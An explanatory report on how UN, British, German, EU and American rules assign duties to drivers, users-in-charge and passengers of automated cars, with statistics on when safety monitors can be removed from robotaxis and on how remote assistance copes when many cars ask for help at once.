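Before an ADSF-1 feature hands over control, it must verify that the fallback user is ready. This should prevent a gap in which neither the car nor the user is driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), one provision on users refers to gaze directed at the area relevant to driving. This suggests that a camera could do part of the checking, although it could not show whether the user has understood what they see. If there is no fallback user, or the user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the regulation's term for a safe state.

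The rules leave a lot to judgement, relying more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and reports from cars in use than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). That fits with leaving the maker to justify the transition period. However, the British description of a draft without a minimum dates from late 2025, and the experts amended the fallback requirements again before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in April 2026 they also recommended dropping an explanation of how the two classes would differ in reaching a safe state, because they had not fully explored the question. A guidance document on applying the rules went to the forum's November session.

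The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the rules but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the fallback user's role must be clear and the same across countries' rules, and that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. The user's duties already differ between countries. A driver who crosses from Germany into France goes from having to notice "obvious circumstances" to having to respond to police and ambulances.

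Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period, around January 30, 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. UN News had reported an earlier date, saying in June that the rules would take effect in roughly a month.

### How far Britain has got

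The Automated Vehicles Act became law in 2024, but the self-driving test did not come into force then. The government cannot authorise any car until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and the principles were still a draft when the Department for Transport opened its consultation on them on June 17, 2026.

The draft has ten principles, including that cars should obey traffic law, respond to hazards in advance, interact safely with the emergency services and drive themselves only within the limits of their design. Interacting safely with the emergency services includes detecting their instructions, so the British scheme adopts the Law Commissions' position in the dispute with France and Australia. No principle mentions driving without a monitor, because the department considers this implicit in the rest.

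The department proposes that self-driving cars should be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. When the Law Commissions asked about the standard, 24 of 89 respondents preferred "safer than the average human driver", 22 preferred the careful and competent standard, and most of the rest suggested something else.

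Either standard would be hard to measure before a car goes on sale. The technology company Mobileye estimated from American statistics that a human driver has an accident about once in every 50,000 hours. A trial of 20 cars, each driving 10 hours a day, would take 250 days to cover that many hours, in which an average driver would have one accident. The department therefore decided against a numerical target and wants to assess how cars behave instead. Two British agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use, at first for trials of commercial services. An examiner can see whether a car gives a cyclist enough room, but is much less likely to see rare silent failures during a test.

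The principles also don't cover how the car hands control back, which the department intends to address in other rules. An earlier call for evidence, which closed on March 5, 2026, asked whether those rules should set a minimum transition period, how long it should be, and whether it should vary with the situation or the user. It also asked whether demands to take over should look and sound alike in different makes of car, which would matter to people driving an unfamiliar hire car. According to the June consultation, another will follow on the details of authorisation. The department favours alignment with the UN regulation, but if the final text of that regulation sets no minimum transition period, Britain will still have to decide whether to require one.

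## What people inside a self-driving car must do

The duties of the person in the driving seat depend on which feature is running. Someone using an assistance feature is still the driver and must watch the road. Under British law, that person becomes a user-in-charge when an authorised self-driving feature takes over. A user-in-charge may look away but must be able to take the wheel after a transition demand. Everyone in a driverless taxi is a passenger.

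The table shows the British position, parts of which still depend on rules that the government has to write.

| | Driver using assistance | User-in-charge | Passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| May look away from the road | No | Yes | Yes |
| May use a hand-held phone | No | No | Yes |
| May be over the drink-drive limit | No | No | Yes |
| May sleep | No | No | Yes |
| Must hold a licence | Yes | Yes | No |
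| Answers for how the car drives | Yes | No, with exceptions | No |

### Drivers who must keep watching

UN Regulation 171 covers assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver watches. Its original text, published by EUR-Lex, requires the car to check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and where their eyes or head are pointing. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. Above 10 km/h, the car must give a series of warnings to a driver who keeps looking away. The distances in the table assume a speed of 30 metres per second.

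| Seconds since the driver looked away | What the car must have done by then | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Asked the driver to look at the road | 150 metres |
| 8 | Repeated the request more strongly, with a sound or vibration | 240 metres |
| 13 | Told the driver to take the controls | 390 metres |
| 18 | Begun to bring itself to a stop | 540 metres |

These are the latest times allowed, and a manufacturer can set earlier ones. But in the earlier examples, the ladder and the drift towards the barrier would both cause harm before the first warning was due.

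A driver can clear the request by looking at the road for a fifth of a second, if the maker considers that long enough for the situation. Makers must have some way of dealing with drivers who keep glancing up and down, but the regulation doesn't specify the method. They must also lock drivers out of the system for the rest of the journey for prolonged inattention, at the latest the second time the car has to begin stopping itself.

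A separate EU rule covers new cars whether or not they have such a system. *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (Popa, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Europe began requiring a camera that watches the driver's face. At more than 50 km/h, the car has to warn a driver who has looked down for about 3.5 seconds, but it does not have to slow down if the driver ignores the warning.

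The UN rules are giving drivers less to do. In January 2026, experts endorsed amendments to Regulation 171 that would let a car overtake without asking the driver first. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but would need to keep them on it elsewhere. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), Norway welcomed the stricter checks on attention but worried that the changes brought assistance too close to self-driving. China asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that the amendments were meant to allow new uses, not to correct safety problems.

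#### Asleep in a Tesla

In September 2026 the American congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the transport secretary what regulators would do about Tesla drivers who sleep while Full Self-Driving (FSD) is on. Despite its name, FSD is an assistance system, and Tesla's manual makes the driver responsible. Krishnamoorthi was responding to an NBC News investigation. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that NBC found 43 videos of owners "asleep or otherwise distracted", so its headline overstates how many were sleeping. NBC also found 13 citations issued to drivers in California.

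The 43 videos show that the safeguards can fail, but not how often drivers fall asleep, because most who do don't film it. Tesla's cabin camera tracks the driver's eyes and head, but owners have defeated it with sunglasses, dolls' heads and photographs of themselves. One owner who sleeps in the car told NBC, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." This is an example of Endsley's automation conundrum, in which people become less able to take over from automation as it becomes more reliable.

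Tesla has also sent drivers mixed messages. In his letter, Krishnamoorthi objects to a prompt that encourages drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD", even though a drowsy driver is a poor monitor and ought to stop. In November 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that the company would in effect allow texting with FSD within a month or two. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* points out that texting while driving is illegal in 49 states. Federal regulators have asked Tesla to explain what Musk wrote about texting with FSD.

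#### The European approval dispute

European drivers get a stricter version of Tesla's system. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in April 2026 after 18 months of testing. According to RDW's *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands*, drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to grasp it at once. Reading a newspaper is neither allowed nor possible, and repeatedly inattentive drivers temporarily lose access to the system. RDW warns that the American and European versions are not comparable, so neither the American videos nor Tesla's American safety record is direct evidence about the European version.

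RDW's main evidence from ordinary use is that nearly 40,000 Teslas drove about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. The document does not define a relevant incident. Even if there were no serious crashes, that distance would be too short to rule out a rate of one every 8 million kilometres with 95 percent confidence, and human drivers have fatal crashes far less often than that. The cars also averaged only 600 kilometres each, while in the American studies drivers' attention got worse over weeks of use. RDW requires monthly reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones, which should help show whether drivers' attention also declines in Europe.

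RDW also relied on more than 1,000 test runs of its own and on data from Tesla. It says it checked how that data was collected and analysed. ETSC cites a June 2026 Reuters report that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data.

Other regulators had doubts about speeding, icy roads and drivers who get round the safeguards against phone use, according to emails described in ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*. Speeding became the main dispute. The Dutch approval originally let drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50 percent. An Estonian official was also worried about speeding but said that Estonia had accepted the system because drivers remain responsible, Just Auto reports. Holding drivers responsible determines who pays the fine, but they still have less time to intervene when the car goes faster.

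Germany negotiated a lower cap of 10 percent above the speed limit, which RDW approved on November 3. The system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, also resets the setting to zero each time the car starts. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) calculates that the highest setting on a French motorway with a 130 km/h limit would fall from 195 to 143 km/h. Braking from 143 km/h still takes 21 percent more distance than braking from 130. RDW has also approved earlier attention warnings, and looking away during a manoeuvre now counts as a full violation.

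About ten other European countries have accepted the Dutch approval. The remaining EU members may decide on December 15, 2026, when a committee of national experts could vote, according to the draft agenda and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 members, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Germany supports it, while France says it will not authorise the system as it stands. If the committee rejects the request, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months, along with the national approvals that rely on it, according to the Danish road authority, cited in TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*.

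The speed cap is an improvement, but it does not answer ETSC's more basic objection. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, ETSC argues that drivers tend to supervise a more capable system less well, and that attention checks can reduce this tendency but not remove it. The software may still prevent more crashes than inattention causes, but only a much longer record, with crashes and distances driven published, could show that.

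#### When the maker shares the blame

A driver who looks away is usually liable for the crash, but the carmaker may be liable as well. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver of a Tesla on Autopilot, an earlier assistance system, had dropped his phone and was reaching for it when the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

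Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator, overriding the car's speed control. In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on the driver and 33 percent on Tesla. It set the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal.

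One jury's verdict shows that a warning in the manual may not be a complete defence, though the verdict does not bind other courts. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much. The driver's duty to watch was never in doubt, and the jury still gave him the larger share of the blame.

### Users-in-charge who may look away

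A user-in-charge must be in the car and in a position to control it, which at present means in the driving seat. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered letting the user stand outside, within sight of the car, but decided that someone who has got out may walk away. The user must be awake, hold a licence for that kind of vehicle and be within the limits for alcohol and drugs, because they may have to drive at short notice. A user who climbs into the back to sleep therefore leaves the car without a user-in-charge.

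While the feature is on, the user may read email or watch a film on the car's built-in screen, which switches off when a transition demand begins. Using a hand-held phone remains illegal, according to the Department for Transport. The Law Commissions had recommended this as a cautious start, until there is more evidence about how users respond to transition demands.

The phone ban is consistent with evidence that holding a device delays a takeover by more than a second. But the regulations do not mention books, which users would also have to put down before taking over. The Law Commissions wanted the Highway Code, the official guide for British road users, to list acceptable and unacceptable activities, with one standard list for each type of feature so that drivers do not have to learn a new one for every make. Many drivers would still miss the list, since a third of motorists in a 2019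 poll had not read the Code since their driving test. The department has asked whether users should have special training and, if so, how often.

#### The British immunity and where it ends

A user-in-charge has immunity from criminal offences that arise from the way the car drives itself. If the car speeds or goes through a red light, the regulator takes the matter up with the authorised self-driving entity, the company responsible for the car's safety. The immunity does not cover the user's own condition, so a drunk user commits an offence even if the car drives well. It also does not cover duties such as insuring the car.

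The immunity can also continue briefly after a handover. Suppose the car drives too close to a lorry, then hands back control a moment before the lorry brakes. The user has a defence if a careful and competent driver could not have avoided the offence.

There are four exceptions. Three are fairly narrow: the user is responsible for where they leave the car, for unpaid tolls, and for the car's driving if they deliberately tamper with its equipment so that it drives itself outside its authorised places and conditions. The fourth matters much more. If the car has issued a proper demand, the user becomes responsible for the driving when the transition period ends, whether or not they have touched the wheel.

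If the period is 20 seconds, a user who ignores the demand to take over is immune for those 20 seconds and responsible afterwards, although nothing in the car has changed. However, the user is not responsible for an offence that results from the car's failure to deal safely with the missed handover, such as swerving into another car while trying to stop.

With a fixed end to the handover period, users know exactly when they have to be in control. But it is less fair to someone who takes the wheel in time and is still steering unsteadily, as the drivers in Merat's simulator were at first. A court could hold that person to the standard of a careful driver when few people could meet it, so the length of the period affects users' risk of prison as well as their risk of crashing.

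Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays people injured when the car causes an accident while driving itself, so they do not have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The user can also claim for their own injuries, unless the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate.

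#### Germany and the American states

Under German law, a person using an approved self-driving feature is still the driver even while they look away, so the drink-driving limits apply. The owner or keeper of the car is liable for injuries even without fault, but the person in the driving seat can avoid civil liability by proving they were not at fault. This may depend on whether they should have noticed the "obvious circumstances" that require them to take over.

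American states differ on who counts as the operator of a self-driving car. Florida treats the automated system as the operator while it is engaged and exempts its user from the state's ban on texting while driving. California's vehicle code defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever caused the system to engage. Someone who texts legally in Florida could be breaking the law by doing the same in California, even in the same car.

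Treating the software as the operator does not settle who pays after a crash. According to a law journal article cited in a Reuters report on TimesLIVE, liability for eyes-off crashes in the United States is unclear. An injured person may have to sue the user, the carmaker or both, as the Benavides family's lawyers did over a system that required the driver to watch the road.

### Why carmakers retreated from eyes-off driving

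Few people can be in this position, because almost no carmaker sells a feature that lets the driver look away from the road. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both put one on sale in Germany. These features cost €6,000 to €7,000 and for a long time worked only in good weather, on approved motorways and at up to 60 km/h, so they were mostly useful in traffic jams. S&P Global reports that BMW is dropping its version from the updated 7 Series and that Mercedes-Benz is expected to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. Stellantis shelved its version in 2025 before putting it on sale.

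A Level 3 motorway system also costs up to $1.5 billion to develop, about twice as much as a Level 2 system that works on city streets as well, according to an industry survey by the consultancy McKinsey. The harder part is making the car keep driving after it has found something it cannot handle. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Reuters that it must do so for at least six seconds and probably much longer. The carmaker is also more likely to be responsible for a crash that happens while the car is driving itself.

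A Level 2 system avoids most of this because the driver remains the safeguard and carries most of the liability. BMW's new assistance system works hands-free at up to 130 km/h and lets the driver confirm a lane change by looking in that direction. The Law Commissions had heard that a firm legal distinction between systems that need monitoring and systems that don't would encourage carmakers to develop the second kind. So far, several carmakers have found it more profitable to improve the first.

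Ford, General Motors and Honda still plan eyes-off systems, and Ford wants to put one in affordable electric cars from 2028. Ford's Doug Field says it can save drivers time, which is the main benefit a Level 2 system cannot offer, since the driver must keep watching the road. Carmakers may also be able to charge a subscription or compete better with Waymo. Sensors and computing are getting cheaper, and Mercedes-Benz plans to return with an improved system in a few years. Whether the new systems do better will probably depend on how much of an ordinary journey they cover, since few people will pay thousands of euros to read email for ten minutes in a traffic jam.

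### Passengers with no driving duty

A passenger in a car with nobody in charge needs no licence and may sleep, drink and use a phone. In Britain, a licensed operator will have to oversee such journeys and deal with problems. The harder cases involve passengers who could affect the driving, or who need help that a human driver would give.

**Intoxicated passengers.** Taking drunk people home is one of the most useful things a driverless car can do, and the law is fairly simple when the car is a taxi. Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to drive or be "in charge" of a vehicle while over the limit, and a passenger in the back of a taxi is doing neither. A drunk owner alone in their own driverless car is at more legal risk if it has a steering wheel, although the Act gives a defence to a person in charge who can show there was no likelihood of their driving. Florida does not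 require a licensed human to operate a fully autonomous vehicle, but its drink-driving law covers anyone in "actual physical control" of a vehicle, which its standard jury instructions define partly as being able to operate it. The owner would have a much stronger argument if the car locked its controls than if they had only promised not to touch them.

When a child rides alone, somebody still has to check the seat belt and decide what to do if the car stops in the wrong place. British drivers are responsible for the seat belts of passengers under 14, and a user-in-charge keeps that duty, but a driverless taxi has no driver to take it on. Waymo lets 14- to 17-year-olds ride alone in Phoenix, using accounts linked to a parent's. A teenager can follow instructions from a support agent, but a five-year-old may not be able to, so an age limit is sensible even if the driving is excellent.

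**Disabled passengers.** A blind person cannot be a user-in-charge, because they cannot get a driving licence, but they can travel alone in a car that needs no user-in-charge. Without a driver, passengers lose the help that taxi drivers give with finding the door, fastening a wheelchair and getting out. If a car reaches its safe state in a live traffic lane, a passenger who can't leave without a ramp may be in more danger than one who can walk to the verge. British authorities deciding whether to permit an automated passenger service must consider what they would learn from it about serving older and disabled people.

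**Passengers with a stop button.** A button that tells the car to pull over does not make the passenger a monitor. It is useful if they feel ill or see smoke, and the car can still select where to stop, but a gentle stop is far too slow to help with the ladder in the road. Some passengers will also be drunk, asleep or too young to drive. If the maker's safety case relied on passengers to press the button when the car missed a hazard, they would in effect be monitors, and the car would fail the British self-driving test.

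**Passengers who can reach the controls.** Sitting within reach of a steering wheel does not create a duty to use it. Under the British definition, a person can be a user-in-charge only while a feature that needs one is engaged, so someone in the front of a driverless taxi is still a passenger. A passenger who grabs the wheel may become a driver. In *Tyler v Whatmore* (1976), an English court held that a front-seat passenger who leaned across and steered with both hands was driving, but in *Jones v Pratt* (1983), a passenger who briefly seized the wheel was held not to be driving. Even a brief grab can be a crime if it is obviously dangerous, because the Road Traffic Act separately prohibits dangerous interference with a vehicle.

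Removing the controls would solve the problem, but without a steering wheel, a passenger or police officer could not move a car that had stopped somewhere dangerous. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, who runs the American road safety regulator, questioned whether driverless cars should need controls.

### One journey in three roles

Suppose Asha is going to a dinner in London once the British rules are fully in force. Her car has an assistance system for ordinary roads and an authorised self-driving feature for motorways, with a 20-second transition period. She leaves the car at a station on the edge of the city and takes a driverless taxi the rest of the way.

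| Time | What happens | Her role and duties |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00:00 | She sets off with the assistance system on | Driver: must watch the road and answers for the driving |
| 18:25:00 | She engages the self-driving feature on the motorway | User-in-charge: may look away, must stay awake, sober and in the seat |
| 18:55:00 | The car issues a transition demand before its exit | User-in-charge: must prepare and take control by 18:55:20 |
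| 18:55:12 | She takes control | Driver again: must watch the road |
| 19:10:00 | She parks and leaves the car | No longer driving, but answers for where she parked |
| 19:15:00 | The taxi sets off | Passenger: may drink, sleep or use her phone |
| 19:40:00 | She gets out | None |

If the car hits a van at 18:40, while it is driving itself and Asha is reading email on the built-in screen, she has committed no driving offence, and her insurer pays the van driver. If she is reading the email on her phone instead, she is still immune from prosecution for the collision but has broken the law on phone use. At 18:10, when she was driving, she would have been legally responsible for both the collision and the phone use.

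If the car demands at 18:55:08 that the person in the driver's seat take over, it must keep driving safely for 12 seconds or until she does. If she takes over and crashes at 18:55:14, a court would ask whether the car had left her in a position that a careful driver could have escaped. If she never responds, she becomes responsible at 18:55:20.

A woman who drank wine at dinner can take a self-driving taxi back to the station at 23:00, because its passengers don't need to be sober. She can't then drive home in her own car, which is parked there. Its self-driving motorway feature needs a sober user-in-charge, and she would have to drive to the motorway herself, so she has to leave the car at the station overnight and stay in the taxi.

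## Moving the monitor out of the vehicle, and doing without one

Most driverless taxi services began with test cars that had a monitor at the wheel. Before removing the monitor, a company has to show that the car is safe enough alone. It can't show this directly from its test miles, because they don't include the crashes the monitor prevented. Once the monitor is gone, evidence builds up slowly, since serious crashes are rare even among human drivers.

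### How many miles it takes

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles with nobody at the wheel and without a death. If deaths happen at random at a steady rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in that distance is

e^(−rn)

By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would have given such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

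e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20, or about 3

Under the rule of three, if no events occur in *n* miles, the event rate is below 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. To show fewer than one death per 100 million miles, a fleet therefore has to drive 300 million miles without a death. If one person dies, the required distance rises to about 474 million miles.

That target is only slightly better than human driving. American drivers have had about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). A hundred test cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would take 30 years to cover 300 million miles. Even Waymo had recorded only 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, and it says it cannot yet make a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

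The rule also holds only if the rate stays the same, but companies keep changing the software and where the vehicles drive. For example, a clean record in Phoenix is little evidence of how safely the vehicles would drive in snow.

Regulators require far fewer miles. Under rules California approved in April 2026, a company must test cars with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to offer a commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum as 50,000 miles at each stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash shows with 95 percent confidence only that the car crashes less than once every 17,000 miles. The average American vehicle is in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles. A car that crashed 18 times as often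 would still have a 5 percent chance of finishing the test without a crash.

The test miles can therefore expose only frequent faults. Evidence about rare ones has to come from the safety case, which California also requires.

### Evidence that comes sooner

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can compare its injury rate with that of human drivers much earlier. The first two rates in the table are the ones Waymo uses for human drivers in its cities.

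| Event | Human rate, or target | Miles without an event needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million |
| Death | 1 per 100 million miles | 300 million |

A real fleet needs more miles than this, because other drivers will hit even a perfect car. Injury rates can also mislead if the software fails in different ways than people do. A car that almost never bumps the vehicle in front, but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian while driving at full speed, could injure fewer people than human drivers do but kill more.

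Simulation can give an estimate of crash risk before the car carries anyone. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulated traffic environment in which researchers ran about 6,000 tests of the planning software in Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The software crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. That is clear evidence against removing a monitor. A good result would have been weaker evidence for removing one, because the researchers gave the software perfect information about surrounding objects and traffic lights. A car that plans well in such a test may still fail to recognise a closed lane.

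Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, with its own software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But these crashes involve only mistakes that humans make, so the test cannot detect new ones that software might introduce.

**Replaying a monitor's interventions** in a simulator to see what the car would have done alone comes closest to estimating the number of dangerous failures in the harm calculation. Suppose a monitor takes over 500 times in a million miles, and 6 of the replays end in a collision. The car also crashes twice despite the monitor. The estimate without a monitor is then 8 crashes per million miles, compared with about 3.3 for the average American vehicle, so the monitor should stay.

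The weakness is that engineers have to guess how everyone else would have reacted. If they assume that pedestrians jump back faster, perhaps only 1 of the 500 replays ends in a collision. The estimate falls to 3, and the car appears slightly better than a human driver although nothing about it has changed. A company should publish these assumptions, or at least show them to the regulator.

Counting takeovers without replaying them is much less useful. California used to make companies report every time a test car left autonomous mode. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department dropped this requirement because the count included routine and precautionary takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". A company with cautious test drivers could look worse than one whose drivers were not watching. Companies must now report takeovers that follow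 a malfunction or degradation of the driving system. The new count is more relevant, but its value will depend on how companies classify failures the car does not detect, such as misreading a lane closure, which a company might argue is not a malfunction.

### What Waymo has published

Waymo has the longest driverless record in the United States, and its results to June 2026 are strong.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
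|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury in a collision at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Injury when one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

Waymo compares its taxis with everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on non-freeway roads in the counties where it operates. It takes their crashes from police records and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. Crash rates vary greatly by location. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco comparison and 1.95 in the Phoenix one, so a fleet with the Phoenix rate would appear to have 71 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers if its owner compared it with San Francisco.

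Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for a federal estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74 percent lower than the human rate instead of 82 percent lower. Waymo makes no such adjustment to the figures for serious injuries.

A more serious objection is that the comparison group includes drivers who fall short of Britain's proposed standard, a careful and competent driver. Nobody knows how many miles careful and competent drivers cover or how often they crash. But even if they had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average, Waymo's rate would be about 64 percent lower than theirs. The human drivers also have older cars, a difference that insurance data help account for. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous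 Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which the taxis had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than recent human-driven models and 92 percent fewer than all human-driven cars.

Waymo does the main analysis itself, and researchers from the insurer Swiss Re worked with the company on the insurance study. But Waymo counts crashes that it must report to the federal road safety regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, and its results support the same conclusion.

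The case for doing without a monitor is therefore good on ordinary streets in these cities. The results don't cover freeways, where Waymo has still driven too few miles for a comparison.

### How Tesla and Aurora removed their monitors

Tesla moved its monitors out of its taxis in Austin, Texas, in stages.

| Date | Position of the monitor |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | In the front passenger seat |
| December 2025 | Not in the car during some tests |
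| January 2026 | Not in the car on some public rides, though another car followed |
| August 2026 | Not in the car on any ride in an outside count |

The first three stages come from Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*. Someone in the passenger seat cannot reach the pedals, so they are a weaker safeguard than a driver against hazards that require hard braking. Someone in a following car has a worse view of the road ahead and has to act through a radio or data link. People who saw the following cars assumed they carried monitors, but nobody had officially confirmed the cars' purpose, according to BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City*.

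Tesla was slow at first to remove the monitors from its robotaxis. In March 2026, Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* reported that only about four of Tesla's 37 Austin taxis still seemed to be running without a monitor, down from eight. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that by August, a count of 170 rides in 54 vehicles had found no monitors. If those rides were typical, the rule of three suggests that fewer than 2 percent of rides still had one. Both counts came from a crowdsourced tracker, not from Tesla, and people who log their rides may not be typical passengers.

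Each stage left the monitor less able to intervene, so each should have followed evidence that the car needed less intervention. The main figure reported for Tesla is one million miles driven without supervision, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. Even if nobody had been hurt in those miles, the injury rate could be as high as 3 per million miles, barely below the 3.25 that Waymo calculates for human drivers in Austin. A single injury crash would raise that upper limit to 4.7, and the record would no longer show that Tesla's cars were safer than human drivers.

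Waymo was in a similar position in early 2023. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles. With so few events, the true rate could have been anywhere from 0.2 to 7.2 per million miles, a range that includes the human average. But Waymo published the collisions alongside its crash reconstructions and collision-avoidance tests, so outsiders could examine more than the distance driven. It also widened its operating conditions slowly. Its engineers had been aiming for freeways since 2009, but Waymo did not carry the public on them without a driver until November 2025.

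Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, removed the person from the driving seat and then put an observer back at the truck manufacturer's request. That request is not evidence that the software was failing, and an observer with no duty to intervene doesn't count as a monitor. An outsider can't tell whether a person behind the wheel is an observer or a monitor, so the company should state what the observer is there to do.

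By February 2026 Aurora was again describing an "active fleet of driverless trucks". *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a letter to the US Senate, refers to the company's published safety reports, which explain its approach, but gives no crash rate. The letter does specify that if a truck requests remote help and nobody answers, the truck must make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. This commitment is useful for decisions about monitors because an assessor can test it.

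### Helping a car from a distance

All these fleets still have people in offices who can help, but their roles vary. British law, for one, makes no distinction between a monitor in the car and a remote employee who watches in order to intervene.

A remote driver steers and brakes, whereas a remote assistant only gives advice or permission. A Waymo taxi that meets an unusual obstruction might send its camera images to an agent, who suggests a path around it. The software then checks whether the path is clear and can reject it. Waymo told the Senate in a letter that its agents do not watch the cars between requests and that nobody can drive one remotely. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but when it wrote the letter it had never used the tool outside training. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take over only when a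 car is stationary or barely moving, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph.

The low speed limit makes sense because of network delay. Suppose the video takes a quarter of a second to reach a remote driver and the driver's command takes as long to return. A car at 30 metres per second travels 15 metres in that half-second, in addition to the 60 metres or more it covers while the person reacts. At 10 mph, it travels just over 2 metres during the same network delay.

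Delay matters less when the person only gives advice, since the car continues to avoid obstacles in the meantime. Waymo says that remote assistants answer in "a matter of seconds" on average and that the car's requests are not designed to help it avoid collisions. A remote assistant therefore doesn't protect against the ladder in the road, or against a silent failure, which the car doesn't detect and so doesn't request help with.

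Remote assistants can also give wrong advice. They see only what the cameras show, cannot feel the car move, and have a few seconds to understand a street that may be thousands of miles away. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) describes a case that the National Transportation Safety Board investigated, in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The software was supposed to reject unsafe advice. This case shows that it can fail to do so, but one case is not enough to tell how often that happens.

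### When many cars ask at once

Most cars need no help most of the time, so one assistant can serve many of them. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43. This works as long as the cars need help at different times.

In a smaller fleet, 10 assistants might serve 400 cars. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every two hours, and each request takes one minute. The assistants then have 200 minutes of work an hour and 600 minutes between them to do it. By the standard formula for queues, only about 1 request in 400 has to wait.

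Then a power cut turns off the traffic lights across half the city. Two hundred cars stop at the affected junctions and send requests for help at the same moment. Each request now takes two minutes because the assistant has to study the junction. The assistants can handle 10 cars every two minutes.

| Assistants on duty | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 minutes | 38 minutes |
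| 20 | 9 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 50 | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 100 | 1 minute | 2 minutes |

The company would need ten times its normal staff to keep every wait to two minutes. Even the first row is optimistic, because it assumes that each car asks only once. If each car has to ask again at another dark junction after five minutes of driving, the queue never clears. With 10 assistants, each car would eventually alternate between five minutes of driving and about 33 minutes of waiting.

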